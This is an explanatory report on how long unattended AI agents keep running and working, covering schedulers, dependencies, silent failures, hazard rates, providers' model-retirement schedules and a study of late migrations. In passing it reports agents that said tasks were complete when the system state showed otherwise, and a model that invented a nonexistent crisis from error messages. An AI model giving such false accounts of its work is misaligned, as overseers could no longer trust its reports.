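# How long abandoned AI agents keep working: software rot, model retirement and hardware failure

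## What an unattended agent needs in order to keep working

An abandoned AI agent is a program that uses a language model to choose and carry out actions, and that is still switched on although nobody maintains it. Its operator may have left the company, lost interest or died, but the program keeps running until a failure or change in something it depends on eventually stops it. It depends on the model, the software libraries around the model, the web services and pages it uses, and the machine it runs on. To estimate how long an agent will last, we therefore start by listing its dependencies, and the easiest way to do that is to follow a small agent through a single round of work.

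### One cycle of a simple agent

One example of an unattended agent is a script that runs every hour on a rented server. It sends a prompt to a hosted model (one that a provider runs on its own computers and makes available to programs over the internet), reads the few web pages the model selects, and posts a summary to a chat channel.

An unattended agent needs something to start it each time it runs. On a Linux server this is usually cron, a small utility that starts programs at set times. If cron stops, no summary appears, even if everything else works. *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes agents that ran around the clock on rented virtual machines in February 2026. They used OpenClaw, an open-source framework that gives a language model memory, tools and a timetable. Their scheduled jobs often failed to run, and people had to notice and restart them by hand,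 until an OpenClaw upgrade on February 10 fixed the problem. Some schedulers also switch jobs off on purpose. GitHub, where programmers store code and can run it on a timer, disables scheduled jobs in a public project after 60 days without activity there, according to its *disable and enable workflows* page.

When the script starts, it loads its libraries, which are other people's code for jobs like fetching a page or reading its contents. The library versions must be compatible with one another and with the installed version of the programming language. The script then reads its credentials, a secret key for the model and another for the chat channel, and opens an encrypted connection to the provider. Both ends must support a common version of the encryption protocol, and the agent's server must accept the provider's certificate, a digital identity document. The certificate has an expiry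 date, so the server's clock must also be roughly right.

The script sends the prompt to the provider's API, the set of requests that the provider's computers accept from other programs. The provider must still offer a model under the name in the script, and the reply must be in a form the script can read. If the reply contains a request for a web page, a tool (here a few lines of code that download pages) has to fetch it. The page must still exist at that address, be open to automated visitors and contain roughly what it used to. The script then sends the summary through the chat service's own API and records on disk which stories it has covered, which requires free disk space. The script also depends on the hardware, the network and the power supply, which the hosting company maintains.

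The accounts for the server and the model must also stay paid up. From here on, we assume that both are charged to a forgotten card or company account that still works. Otherwise, many agents would stop at the first unpaid invoice, or at the end of any grace period the supplier allows.

*Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (Shah, Morovati and colleagues, 2026) examined 385 faults from the problem reports and code fixes of 40 open-source agent projects. Of these, 72 were in dependencies and the software environment, 48 in the interface to the model, 21 in files, databases and similar resources, and 19 in access to outside services, including credentials. The most common cause was mismatched data formats, at 28.0%, followed by "dependency drift" at 21.9%. The counts suggest that someone who monitors only the model will miss many faults. They can't be turned into a failure rate for unattended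 agents, because these projects were under active development, and developers' changes cause faults that an untouched agent would never have.

### The same agent with its own model

If the model runs on a computer that the operator bought, its weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model, are stored on the local disk with the software that runs them.

| What must work | Hosted model, rented server | Self-hosted agent |
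|---|---|---|
| Scheduler | Needed | Needed |
| Libraries | Needed | Needed, plus the software that runs the model |
| Credentials | For the model and the chat channel | For the chat channel only |
| Encrypted connection | To the model, the pages and the channel | To the pages and the channel |
| Model | The provider must go on serving it | A local file that no provider can withdraw |
| Tools and web pages | Needed | Needed |
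| Storage | The hosting company replaces failed disks | Nobody replaces a failed disk |
| Power and hardware | The hosting company's job | Nobody's job |

Running the model locally removes only the agent's dependence on the model's provider. That is a large dependence, since providers retire models on published schedules, but the agent now relies on a machine that no one looks after. It also still has all its other dependencies on the outside world. An agent that only sorted files on its own disk would avoid most of those too, but few outsiders would have reason to care whether it was still running.

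An agent's running on someone's home computer is weak evidence that it is self-hosted in this sense. OpenClaw runs on the user's own machine but connects to whichever model the user picks, which is often a hosted one. An agent whose model has public weights may not be self-hosted either. Four of the six agents that Shapira and colleagues describe used Kimi K2.5, which anyone may download, but it is far too large for those agents' 20-gigabyte disks, so the model was running somewhere else. An agent can also use hosted models as a fallback for a self-hosted one, which can keep it working but adds to the things it needs. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a personal assistant with about 40 scheduled jobs that tries a self-hosted model first and falls back on commercial services. When the main model became unavailable one day, daytime jobs had already used up the fallback's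 free quota, and the evening digest failed two days running.

### Why unchanged software stops working

Software rot is the gradual failure of unchanged software because the things it depends on change. The name began as a joke. The Jargon File, a long-running glossary of programmers' slang, has an entry on *bit rot*, the mock theory that the bits in a file decay like radioactive atoms. Stray particles and failing disks can corrupt data, but this is rare, and computers have circuits to catch it. The glossary's entry on *software rot* gives the more usual explanation, that a program's assumptions go out of date. Its example is business programs, written in the language COBOL, that stored years as two digits and broke at the start of 2000 even though their code had not changed.

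The computer scientist M. M. Lehman developed a more serious version of the idea after studying IBM's programming process in 1968 and then the growth of its operating system OS/360. Lehman's *Laws of Software Evolution Revisited* gives his law of Continuing Change, which dates from the mid-1970s, as saying that a program in real use "must be continually adapted else it becomes progressively less satisfactory". The law covers only programs that do a job in the world. *Programs, life cycles, and laws of software evolution* (2020), a summary of Lehman's 1980 paper of the same name, distinguishes these from programs that are completely defined by a specification. A routine that sorts a list is of the second kind, and will be as correct in fifty years as it is today. The hourly agent contains plenty of such routines, but its ability to produce a decent summary depends on the model, the pages and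 the channel being as its author assumed.

Lehman gave two reasons for the decline. Users expect more as they gain experience and see alternatives. Also, every program is built on assumptions about its surroundings, many of them never spelled out, and a growing share of these become false as the world changes. The second reason applies fully to an abandoned agent, but the first mostly doesn't, since nobody is left to be dissatisfied. Lehman's laws can't be used to predict how fast the decline will happen, because they rest on too little data. Lehman conceded that even the best-documented of the five or so systems behind them supplied only about twenty data points.

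In *Sustainable software and reproducible research*, the computational scientist Konrad Hinsen (2017) objected to the word "rot" because the software itself hasn't changed. It fails because the software it depends on has changed, much as a house collapses when an earthquake moves its foundations. Hinsen proposed the term "software collapse" instead, and used it again in *Dealing With Software Collapse* (2019). He divides scientific software into four layers. From bottom to top, these are the operating system and other general infrastructure, widely shared scientific libraries, the tools of a particular discipline, and scripts written for a single project. A change in any layer can break the layers above it. The project scripts are the most vulnerable, since almost nobody maintains them once the project ends.

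The hourly agent is a top-layer script in this position. Hinsen's layers mostly sit on a single computer, where they stay the same unless a person or an automatic updater installs updates, but much of what an agent depends on runs on other people's machines, which it reaches over a network. The owners of those machines keep changing them for their own reasons, so an agent can fail even if no program file on its own disk has changed since its operator left.

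Hinsen compared the possible responses to changes in the software beneath a program to the choices of house owners in an earthquake zone: accept a short life and rebuild, repair the damage after each tremor, build something that can stand the shaking, or find steadier ground. Rebuilding and repair need a person. In 2017, Hinsen knew of no proven technique for making programs that withstand such changes. A language model that reads an error message and corrects the code that caused it might now count as one, if it can do this unsupervised.

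### Running and working

An agent is running while its process is alive, and working while it still completes its task. The hourly script has no process between cycles, so it counts as running for as long as the scheduler keeps starting it. An agent can run for a long time without working.

If the provider retires the model, the request returns an error and the script exits. This is a loud failure, in which an error stops the agent and an operator who looked at the log would see why. Cron still starts the script again every hour, so with nobody to intervene it can fail 8,760 times a year. If a news site instead puts its articles behind a cookie notice, the download succeeds, the model summarises the notice, and the summary goes out on time. This is a silent failure, in which the agent carries on but achieves nothing or does the wrong thing.

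The outcome often depends on a few lines of error-handling code. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) describes a test in which the model rejected every request because of one unsupported setting. The surrounding program caught and discarded the error, so each task failed after exactly one call to the model while the log looked plausible. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports on Who&When, a collection of failed agent runs. In 45% of the runs in its hand-crafted part, the provider's content filter crashed the run, and the software around the agents then issued a final answer that no agent had produced.

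Wu's record of the personal assistant is the best evidence on how long such failures last. It covers eight weeks and documents 22 incidents in which automated checks passed while something was broken, for between 13 hours and 60 days. In the longest, the operating system was blocking a backup to an external disk. In another, the agent saved some notes in a file called HEARTBEAT.md, a name OpenClaw reserves for its periodic check-ins. From then on the model answered every message with the code for "nothing to report", which the software strips out before delivery, so the user received nothing for 13 hours even though every component worked as designed. In a third, error messages leaked into the material for a nightly digest, and the model turned them into an analysis of a nonexistent crisis at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

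All of this comes from one system, and Wu selected the incidents for being silent, so they can't show what share of failures are silent. Roughly 70% of the incidents ended after a person reading the output noticed that something was off. If nobody reads an abandoned agent's output, there is no particular reason for a silent failure to end after 60 days, or even 600. The agent's own reports can't be relied on either, since Shapira and colleagues saw agents report tasks as complete when the state of the system contradicted them. A live process, regular network traffic and fresh posts show that an agent is running, but to learn whether it is doing its job, someone has to compare its output with what it was meant to produce.

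### Fixed dates, random failures and wear

The parts on the list fail in different ways. Some stop working on a date that is known or can be worked out in advance, such as when a model is retired, a certificate expires or GitHub's 60-day cut-off is reached. Others fail at random. The owner of a web page may delete it this week or in six years, and the page's age does little to help predict when. Fans and disks wear out, so they become more likely to fail as they get older.

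Random failures can be described by a hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that something still working will fail. If 1,000 identical agents have a constant hazard rate of 5% a month, about 50 fail in the first month, and 47 or 48 of the remaining 950 fail in the second. The half-life is about 13.5 months, so a quarter of the agents are still running after 27 months. An agent that has lasted two years still has the same 5% chance of failing in the next month as it had at the start. If the agents had a fixed end date instead, all 1,000 would run until that day and then stop together. Wear would make the monthly hazard rate rise gradually above 5%.

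A constant hazard rate is a simplification, but it is less restrictive than it sounds. According to the statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards agency, one can approximate any failure curve by giving each week or month its own constant rate.

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) uses "half-life" for task length rather than calendar time. An agent's half-life in this sense is the length of task, measured by how long a human would need, at which it succeeds half the time. Ord has since concluded that the hazard in such tasks probably isn't constant. But *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) describes a problem in those data that also applies to abandoned agents. If a group mixes fragile and sturdy members, the fragile ones drop out first, and the group's hazard falls even though no member has become safer. Say half the agents have a hazard of 10%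 a month and half 1%. The group's average starts at 5.5%, and after a year the survivors average about 3.2%. So an agent still working after a year is probably one of the sturdier ones, and the group's starting average would underestimate how long it has left.

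## How to find the retirement date of a hosted model

The first fixed date to look up for an agent on a hosted model is the model's retirement date, when the provider stops answering requests for it. Finding this date requires the exact model name the agent sends, the company that answers the request, and that company's current retirement page. The model name is usually in the agent's code, settings or logs. Someone with access to the operator's account can also check its usage records. For example, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lets customers export their usage by model and API key. An outsider who knows only that an agent "uses Claude" can only estimate a range of dates.

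### Reading a retirement page

Providers announce most retirements in advance and call the model deprecated until its last day. A deprecated model works as it did before, so the agent's behaviour doesn't reveal the retirement date. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page, the company's API returns a 404 ("not found") error for requests to a retired model. Repeated 404 errors from the model's address in an agent's log therefore suggest that its model has been retired.

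In November 2026, OpenAI's page listed gpt-5 and gpt-5-2025-08-07 in one row, with a notice date of June 11, 2026, a shutdown date of December 11, and gpt-6.1-sol as the recommended replacement. OpenAI doesn't redirect old requests to the replacement, so an agent that still asks for gpt-5 on December 12 will get an error. Programs can also read the shutdown date from the shutdown_date field in the API's list of models.

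Most current models have no retirement date yet. For these, the most a page offers is a minimum notice period or an earliest date.

| Provider | Minimum notice | Dates for active models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months for general models, 3 for specialised variants and image models, as little as 2 weeks for previews | None |
| Anthropic | 60 days for publicly released models | "Not sooner than" a date one year after release |
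| Google | No fixed period; a date follows once the next stable version is out | "Not before" dates for some models |

OpenAI's specialised variants include versions tuned for chat or programming. The company also reserves the right to retire models faster for safety or compliance reasons. Google's entries come from Google Cloud's page of May 2026, which gave October 16, 2026 as the earliest retirement date for three Gemini 2.5 models. Google's previews can also go quickly. Its Gemini API changelog shows a preview of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite shutting down on May 25, 2026, 18 days after the announcement.

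Anthropic promised at least six months' notice on an older version of its page. Since December 2025, all its notices have run for 60 to 62 days, so 60 days is now the likely notice period as well as the worst case.

A model can stay available long after its earliest retirement date. In 2023, OpenAI said it would retire gpt-4-0314, the first version of GPT-4, in June 2024 at the earliest, but it kept the model until March 26, 2026. Anthropic has stayed closer to the one-year mark. It retired Claude Opus 4.1 exactly a year after the date in the model's name. Claude Haiku 4.5 passed its earliest date on October 15, 2026 and is still active. Anthropic hasn't announced its retirement, so under the 60-day notice rule it can't retire the model before early February 2027.

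Providers also email customers who use a deprecated model, which may help an investigator with access to the operator's mailbox. The emails and the page don't always match. One thread on the OpenAI Developer Forum pointed out that OpenAI had emailed customers about the end of its text-to-speech models without listing it on the page, though it was listed by November.

### When providers depart from their own rules

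On October 14, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini on January 14, 2027. Under OpenAI's policy, three months' notice is enough for specialised variants, but general models should get at least six. OpenAI's page doesn't put the four models in either class, but they are unlike its examples of specialised variants, which are chat, programming and "deep research" versions. The page also cites no safety or compliance reason. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) also treats the four as general models and notes that OpenAI gave no reason for the short notice. OpenAI seems not to have followed its policy, so for any OpenAI model without an announced shutdown date, three months is a safer minimum to assume than six.

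A provider can also change its notice policy. In August 2026, the three-month notice period on OpenAI's *Deprecations* page applied only to specialised variants. By November it also applied to image models, and on November 10 OpenAI gave gpt-image-2 three months' notice. Earlier image models had received six months.

Google's assurances have lasted even less time. On September 18, 2026, Google restricted its Gemini 2.5 models to existing users but said they were not deprecated and would stay available "until further notice". It gave that notice 45 days later, on November 2, and the notice took effect for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash on December 1.

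When a provider changes a model's announced retirement date, it usually chooses a later one. Between the late-2025 and August 2026 copies of OpenAI's page, codex-mini-latest gained 27 days, the GPT-4o previews for live speech gained about six weeks, and the test version of the interface those previews used gained more than ten weeks. In June 2025, Google Cloud gave February 5, 2026 as the end date for Gemini 2.0 Flash, but the model lasted until June 1. The only date here that moved earlier was for new fine-tuning jobs, in which customers train their own version of a model and which a running agent doesn't need. OpenAI will stop accepting them on December 15 instead of January 6, according to Digital Matters' *AI Model Deadlines, December 15 to January 22* (2026).

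### How long models have lasted

The table below gives the lifespans of twelve general-purpose models on their makers' own services, with dates from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Cloud and endoflife.date, a website that tracks when products lose support. For Claude models, the lifespan is counted from the date in the model's name, which can be a few days before the release.

| Model | Start | Retirement | Months |
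|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | March 14, 2023 | March 26, 2026 | 36 |
| Claude Opus 3 | February 29, 2024 | January 5, 2026 | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 (June version) | June 20, 2024 | October 28, 2025 | 16 |
| GPT-4o (August version) | August 6, 2024 | January 14, 2027 (scheduled) | 29 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (September version) | September 24, 2024 | September 24, 2025 | 12 |
| o1 | December 17, 2024 | October 23, 2026 | 22 |
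| Gemini 2.0 Flash | February 5, 2025 | June 1, 2026 | 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 19, 2025 | February 19, 2026 | 12 |
| o3 | April 16, 2025 | December 11, 2026 (scheduled) | 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 5, 2025 | August 5, 2026 | 12 |
| GPT-5 | August 7, 2025 | December 11, 2026 (scheduled) | 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 29, 2025 | November 30, 2026 | 14 |

The median is 16 months, or 18 months without the two Google models. The second figure agrees with *Future agents shouldn't care about being undeployed for misbehavior*, a LessWrong post that puts the median for OpenAI and Anthropic models at about 1.5 years and says recent retirements have come much faster.

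Recent models can make lifespans look shorter than they are. A model released in 2025 can have a retirement date by now only if it was fairly short-lived, and any longer-lived models from that year would be missing from the table. But the table is missing almost no models released up to autumn 2025, because Anthropic has retired every Claude model it released before October 2025, and OpenAI has set retirement dates for all its main text models up to GPT-5.1, released that November.

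Lifespans have shortened among these models. The dated versions of GPT-4o, all from 2024, last 26 to 29 months, while OpenAI's main models from 2025 last 16 to 21. Claude models released in 2024 lasted 12 to 25 months, and those from 2025 with a retirement date last 12 to 15. The trend may not continue at OpenAI. GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025 and has no retirement date yet, so with six months' notice it would last at least 18 months, longer than GPT-5.

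Specialised variants are retired much sooner. GPT-5.1-Codex, a programming model, lasted eight months, and the chat version of GPT-5.3 lasted five. The median above is therefore a poor estimate for a model with "codex" or "chat" in its name.

### What changes the date for a particular agent

A model name can be a snapshot, tied to one fixed version, or an alias, which the provider can point to a newer version. GPT-4's first snapshot ended after 36 months, but the alias gpt-4 lasted 43 because OpenAI had pointed it to a later snapshot. Some aliases have no end date. Google's gemini-flash-latest moved to a preview of Gemini 3 Flash in January 2026 and to Gemini 3.5 Flash in May. OpenAI's chat-latest points to the model ChatGPT currently uses, and OpenAI's *Changelog* records switches to new versions on June 24, August 6 and October 7, 2026. For an agent that uses one of these names, the date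 that matters is the next switch, which providers don't publish in advance.

Not every undated name is an alias of this kind. Anthropic's claude-opus-4-5 is a shorter name for the November 2025 snapshot, and the two retire together on January 22, 2027. It is less clear whether gpt-4o retires with its snapshots, because OpenAI's notice lists the dated snapshots but not the plain name. Digital Matters advises assuming that the plain names stop on the same day. The opposite happened in April, when OpenAI listed the alias gpt-4-turbo but not the snapshot behind it, and a developer complained in *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's forum.

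Google now often redirects requests for an old model to a newer one instead of rejecting them. In a notice for December 1, 2026, reposted in Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, Google announced that from that day requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro would go to Gemini 3.8 Flash, and requests for Gemini 2.5 Flash to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Google warned of breaking changes, so programs written for the old model may fail with the new one. The same notice announced that Gemini 4 Carbon will replace Gemini 4 Argon, released on October 13, on December 15. Both accept requests in the same format, so an agent should keep working, though Carbon can think for longer on hard tasks and a script with a short timeout might fail. Google redirected Gemini 3.7 Flash after eight weeks, on the day of the announcement. If a model's life ends when its own weights are no longer used to answer requests, Google's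 recent models have some of the shortest lives anywhere, though their names keep working for longer.

The same model can also have different retirement dates at different companies. Anthropic's dates apply to services it runs itself, while Amazon Bedrock and Google's Claude service set their own. An answer on Microsoft Learn gives March 31, 2026 as the end of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o in Microsoft's standard deployments, and October 1 in other deployment types. OpenAI is keeping that version until January 2027. GitHub's *Upcoming deprecation of GPT-4.1* (2026) set June 1 as that model's last day in its programming assistant, seven months before OpenAI's date. Google has two dates for one of its own models, text-embedding-004, which turns text into numbers for searching. The model ended on the Gemini API in January 2026, but Google Cloud's page from last May listed its end date as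 April 2027.

News reports of a model's retirement can also be confusing, because they often concern the provider's chat app rather than its API. When OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, it said the API would not change for the time being. Agents that called GPT-4o through the API could use it for another eleven months.

A fine-tuned model now shuts down at the same time as the model it was trained from. In the past, it could run longer. OpenAI shut down one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo in September 2024 but let customers' fine-tuned versions of it run until October 2026. OpenAI also sells dedicated capacity, which can keep a model available to one customer after its shutdown date. The customer has to arrange this with the sales team, so it can help an abandoned agent only if the operator did so before disappearing, or if the agent runs on a company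 account that has such a contract.

### When the name still works but the request doesn't

Many agents send settings along with the model name and prompt. The best known is temperature, a number that controls how randomly the model chooses words. Programmers often set it to zero to make the output more consistent.

Anthropic has stopped supporting temperature and two related settings. Its newest API version, dated October 21, 2026, rejects any request that includes them. Each request specifies its API version, so an untouched script normally stays on an older one. But older versions also reject a non-default temperature in requests to Claude models numbered 4.7 or later.

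Suppose an operator's company runs a gateway, a program that passes requests on to providers, and the gateway has an alias for "the newest Claude Opus". The agent uses this alias and sets the temperature to zero. It works as long as the alias points to Opus 4.6. When an administrator points the alias to Opus 4.7, the API returns a 400 error, the code for a request it can't accept, every time. The agent keeps running but can't do its work, even though its alias is valid and the model is available. If its settings had used the snapshot name instead, the agent would have kept working until the snapshot was retired.

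This can happen with Google's models even without a gateway. The breaking changes in Google's December redirection include the removal of temperature and similar settings, a new way to set how long the model thinks, and stricter checks on tool calls. An agent that ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro in November may therefore have been running without working since December 1. If the new model ignores an old setting instead of rejecting it, the agent keeps working, but perhaps with different results. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra doesn't accept a custom temperature either, so an old script can have the same problem with models from all three companies.

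Providers also retire whole interfaces. OpenAI's Assistants API stored conversations and ran tools for programs. Its first test version ended on December 18, 2024. In August 2025, OpenAI gave a year's notice for the rest, which shut down on schedule on August 26, 2026. Agents built on the API stopped working that day, even those using GPT-4o, which was not due to retire for almost five months. OpenAI has since set November 30, 2026 as the end date for Agent Builder, a tool for assembling agents, and for the prompts that customers stored on its servers. OpenAI lists features and interfaces in a separate table from models, so both tables need checking.

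### Why providers retire models, and what happens to the weights

Anthropic says it retires models to free capacity for new ones. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that the cost of keeping models available grows roughly in proportion to their number. Google gave a similar reason for restricting Gemini 2.5 to existing users. OpenAI says it retires models to improve reliability and make it easier for developers to choose a model, and in 2025 it also mentioned declining use. These reasons suggest that retirements will continue as long as the companies keep releasing models, and that an agent's steady use of an old model will do little to keep that model available.

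Anthropic has committed to preserving its models' weights long after it retires them, and hopes to make past models publicly available again. It has partly done so for Claude Opus 3, which it retired on January 5, 2026. Paying users can still talk to the model in Anthropic's chat app, and developers can apply for API access.

This changes nothing for most abandoned agents, because somebody has to apply for access. But an agent whose operator obtained access before disappearing could still be using Opus 3 today, with no published end date. Anthropic has made no similar promise for other models. If it did restore an old model under its old name, a script that had been failing every hour for years could start working again, provided nothing else had broken in the meantime.

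### An agent set up on December 1, 2026

The table shows how long the model would last if an operator set up an agent on December 1, 2026 and never touched it again, depending on the model name in the agent's script. For the two models without a retirement date, the figures are estimates based on the lifespans of each company's main 2025 models, counted from release (12 to 15 months at Anthropic and 16 to 21 at OpenAI).

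| Model in the script | Published information | Expected end | Time after set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Shutdown on December 11, 2026 | That day | 10 days |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Redirected from December 15, 2026 | Probably continues on Gemini 4 Carbon | 2 weeks on the original model |
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | Shutdown on January 14, 2027 | That day | 6 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Retirement on January 22, 2027 | That day | 7 weeks |
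| Claude Opus 5.5 | Not sooner than September 22, 2027 | September to December 2027 | 10 to 13 months |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | No date | March to August 2028 | 15 to 21 months |

The first few rows are plausible because tutorials and sample code often contain old model names. An operator who copied one could have started with a model that was days from retirement.

If the agent used a new model from OpenAI or Anthropic, a reasonable estimate is that the model will be retired between September 2027 and August 2028, about 10 to 21 months after set-up. The start of the range is firmer than the end, because Anthropic has committed to its date, while the OpenAI estimate assumes that lifespans have stopped shrinking. OpenAI's promise of six months' notice guarantees that GPT-6.2 Sol will be available only until early June 2027, and three months' notice, as for GPT-4o, would guarantee it only until early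 March. But OpenAI has not yet retired a main model anywhere near that young. The shortest life it has set for a recent general model is just over 12 months, for the small GPT-5.4 nano. With the same lifespan, GPT-6.2 Sol would be available until about the end of November 2027.

Past Google models have lasted from eight weeks to about 17 months, and redirection may keep an agent running after its model is retired, so a range in months would be of little use for a new model. It is more useful to check Google's notices each month and to check whether the agent still produces sensible output after every redirection.

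## What happens to applications when their model is retired

When a provider retires a model, someone usually has to change the code of each application that uses it, and even in maintained projects, developers tend to do this late. The best evidence is *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026), a study of public projects on GitHub. Kim estimates that developers made 82% of migrations (changes from a retired model to another one) after the old model had shut down. The study includes only projects that someone updated, so it can't measure what happens to abandoned agents, but it does show how applications break and how much work it takes to repair them.

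### How Kim counted late migrations

Programmers save changes to a project as commits, each with a date and a short message. Kim searched GitHub for commits whose messages combined the name of a retired model or interface with words such as "deprecated" or "migrate", and collected 22,555 from 17,703 projects, dated from 2024 to September 2026. Kim then matched the commits to a table of 46 retirements at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and kept only those whose messages seemed to describe a move away from the retired model. This left 5,139 commits, 3,933 of them about models that had already shut down.

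Many of these matches were wrong. Two coders independently read a sample of 300 commits, 50 from before and 50 from after the shutdown for each provider, and agreed that only 62% were genuine migrations. Others updated lists of available models, or moved an application to the model instead of away from it. These false matches were more common before the shutdown than after, which made developers seem to migrate earlier than they did. Kim therefore weighted each group of commits by its share of genuine migrations, which raised the share of late migrations from 72% to 82% (95% confidence interval 79% to 84%).

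The median migration came 39 days after the shutdown. Of the late migrations, 9% came within a week, 27% within a month and 55% within three months. Popular projects did no better than obscure ones. Experience didn't seem to help much either. The 85 projects that went through two or more retirements were late 73% of the time, both at the first and at later ones.

A late commit doesn't prove that the application had broken. Some applications may not have been in use, or may have stopped using the model before the shutdown. The coders classed 40% of the genuine late migrations as repairs to a live application, 45% as planned changes with no mention of a failure, and 14% as tidying model lists. If 82% of migrations were late and 40% of those were repairs, about a third of all migrations fixed something that had visibly broken. The figure could be higher, since programmers don't always mention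 the failure in the commit message.

### Notice periods and unread warnings

Migrations were late in 89% of cases for Anthropic's models, which mostly had about two months' notice, but in only about 13% for OpenAI's Assistants API, which had a year. Kim calculates that multiplying the notice period by about 2.7 cuts the odds of a late migration by roughly three quarters.

The Assistants API probably accounts for much of this effect. Moving off it meant rewriting code instead of changing a model name, and Kim acknowledges that this may have encouraged developers to plan ahead. Among OpenAI models with about six months' notice, the late share ranged from 59% to 97%, and across 13 retirements the link between notice and lateness was only moderate (correlation −0.53, p = 0.06). A longer notice period can keep an abandoned agent's model available for longer, but nobody will use the extra time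 to change the agent's code.

If the operator has gone, retirement emails from Anthropic and OpenAI may go to a mailbox that is closed or that nobody reads. Developers of maintained projects can miss these notices too. Kim describes some who first learned of a retirement from a 404 error, and points out that the emails may not reach developers when the account belongs to a contractor.

Sometimes the program itself receives a warning that its model will be retired. Users in *Which models should we switch to since current model gives message*, a thread on the forum of the course provider DeepLearning.AI, quoted a message that Claude Sonnet 3.7 "will reach end-of-life on February 19th, 2026". An abandoned agent would at best write this to a log that nobody reads, though an investigator who later opens the log may find the retirement date.

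### How applications break

The application usually gets an explicit 404 error, and the part that needs the model stops working. One developer in Kim's sample wrote that "every outreach draft 404'd after discovery succeeded", so the program's earlier stage still worked. The error may not stand out in the log. *Open AI model gpt-4-32k-0314 can not be accessed*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, quotes a log line from four days after that model's shutdown in June 2025, in which the program recorded the full 404 message only as a warning.

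The failure was silent in 14 of the 180 genuine migrations that Kim used for this count (8%). These programs caught the error and replaced it with something else, such as an apology in the chat window, an empty result or canned demonstration data. In one application for recognising dogs, "breed identification always returned 'Golden Retriever'". Another project's analysis feature failed unnoticed for weeks after Google shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash. The true share is probably higher, because a developer can describe a silent failure in a commit only after discovering it.

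A third kind of failure occurs when someone changes the model's name but the application then gets a different error, because the new model doesn't support an old setting such as temperature. About 7.5% of the commits mention changes to such settings.

### How large the repair is

Developers edited source code in 94% of migrations and changed only configuration or documentation files in the other 6%, so in nearly all projects the model's name was written into the program. Kim's medians show that the size of the change depended mainly on what the application did.

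| Type of application | Files changed | Lines added | Late (unweighted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only sends prompts | 2 | 6 | 73% |
| Agent with tools | 5 | 63 | 72% |
| Searches stored documents for the model | 7 | 155 | 58% |
| Uses a fine-tuned model | 14 | 693 | 65% |

Fine-tuned applications need the most work because their owners have to replace the custom model as well as its name. There were only 62 of them, so the figures in that row are rough. The figure for agents may be too low. Among the migrations the coders confirmed as genuine, agents and the two types below them in the table each had a median of between 224 and 411 added lines.

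Few developers checked whether the new model did the job as well as the old one, and only 4.5% of the commit messages mention a set of tests for this. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes a more careful replacement in a commercial question-answering system with 5.3 million interactions a month. The team compared candidate models on correctness, style and when they refused to answer, and used a limited number of human judgements to calibrate automatic scores. Nobody does this for an abandoned agent, even when its model is replaced automatically.

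### When the model changes without a developer

Some providers redirect requests for a retired model instead of rejecting them. Google now often does this, and xAI's *Grok Model Retirement on May 15, 2026* describes the same approach for eight models. Requests for most of them now go to Grok 4.3, and xAI told customers they did not need to change their code, though they would pay the new model's price. An abandoned agent that used Grok 3 could therefore have kept running after the model was retired, without any error.

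On Microsoft's cloud, what happens to an abandoned agent when its model is retired depends on a setting the operator chose. According to Microsoft, a standard deployment can upgrade automatically when a new default version comes out, upgrade when its current version expires, or never upgrade, in which case it returns errors after the retirement. Anyone with access to the account can check the setting.

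Companies that connect agents to model providers decide for themselves how to handle each retirement, and their decisions vary. Make, a platform for building automated workflows, announced in *OpenAI model deprecations on March 26, 2026* that workflows using several old GPT-4 models would continue on GPT-4.1, although the menu might still show the old name. But when Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 in June, Make warned that workflows using them would fail, and it gave a similar warning about two OpenAI chat models in August.

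A host can also replace a model before it is shut down, and the change can harm agents that relied on it. Retell AI, which hosts voice agents, moved its customers from Gemini 2.5 Flash to a Gemini 3 model on May 2, 2026, ahead of a shutdown planned for June that Google then postponed. In *Why gemini 2.5 flash is removed?*, the customer aamran complained that an agent with prompts written for the old model no longer worked properly. An abandoned agent would stay in that state because nobody would be there to complain or adjust its prompts.

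### Fallback layers

Some programs send their requests through an abstraction layer, software that separates them from any one provider and can often switch to a different model. Kim found that only 3% of migrations were in code that already had a layer. Of these, 70% were late, compared with 72% of migrations in code without one. Developers added a median of 20 lines in projects with a layer and 8 in projects without, which doesn't support Kim's conclusion that a layer makes the repair smaller. The difference may be because larger applications are more likely to have a layer. The 3% may be too low, because a program that switched models successfully on its own might never have needed a commit.

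A layer between an unattended agent and its model keeps the agent working only if it has another model to try and switches to it when the retired model returns an error. *Model Fallbacks* describes how OpenRouter, a service that gives programs access to many companies' models, tries the models on a customer's list in order. By default, any error moves it to the next model, and if the last one fails too, the program receives the last model's error. OpenClaw's *Model failover* describes a similar list, which also covers scheduled jobs unless the operator has turned it off. OpenClaw goes back to the preferred model at the start of each turn, so an agent that runs hourly could log a 404 error every time and still work normally with its second-choice model.

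An agent with a list of fallback models can still fail when its main model is retired. *Treat upstream catalogs as mutable*, by the developer yongrean, describes an agent for handling Gmail messages that failed in every cycle after OpenRouter withdrew a free model. Its code switched to the fallback models only when it ran out of credit or hit a usage limit, not when a model no longer existed.

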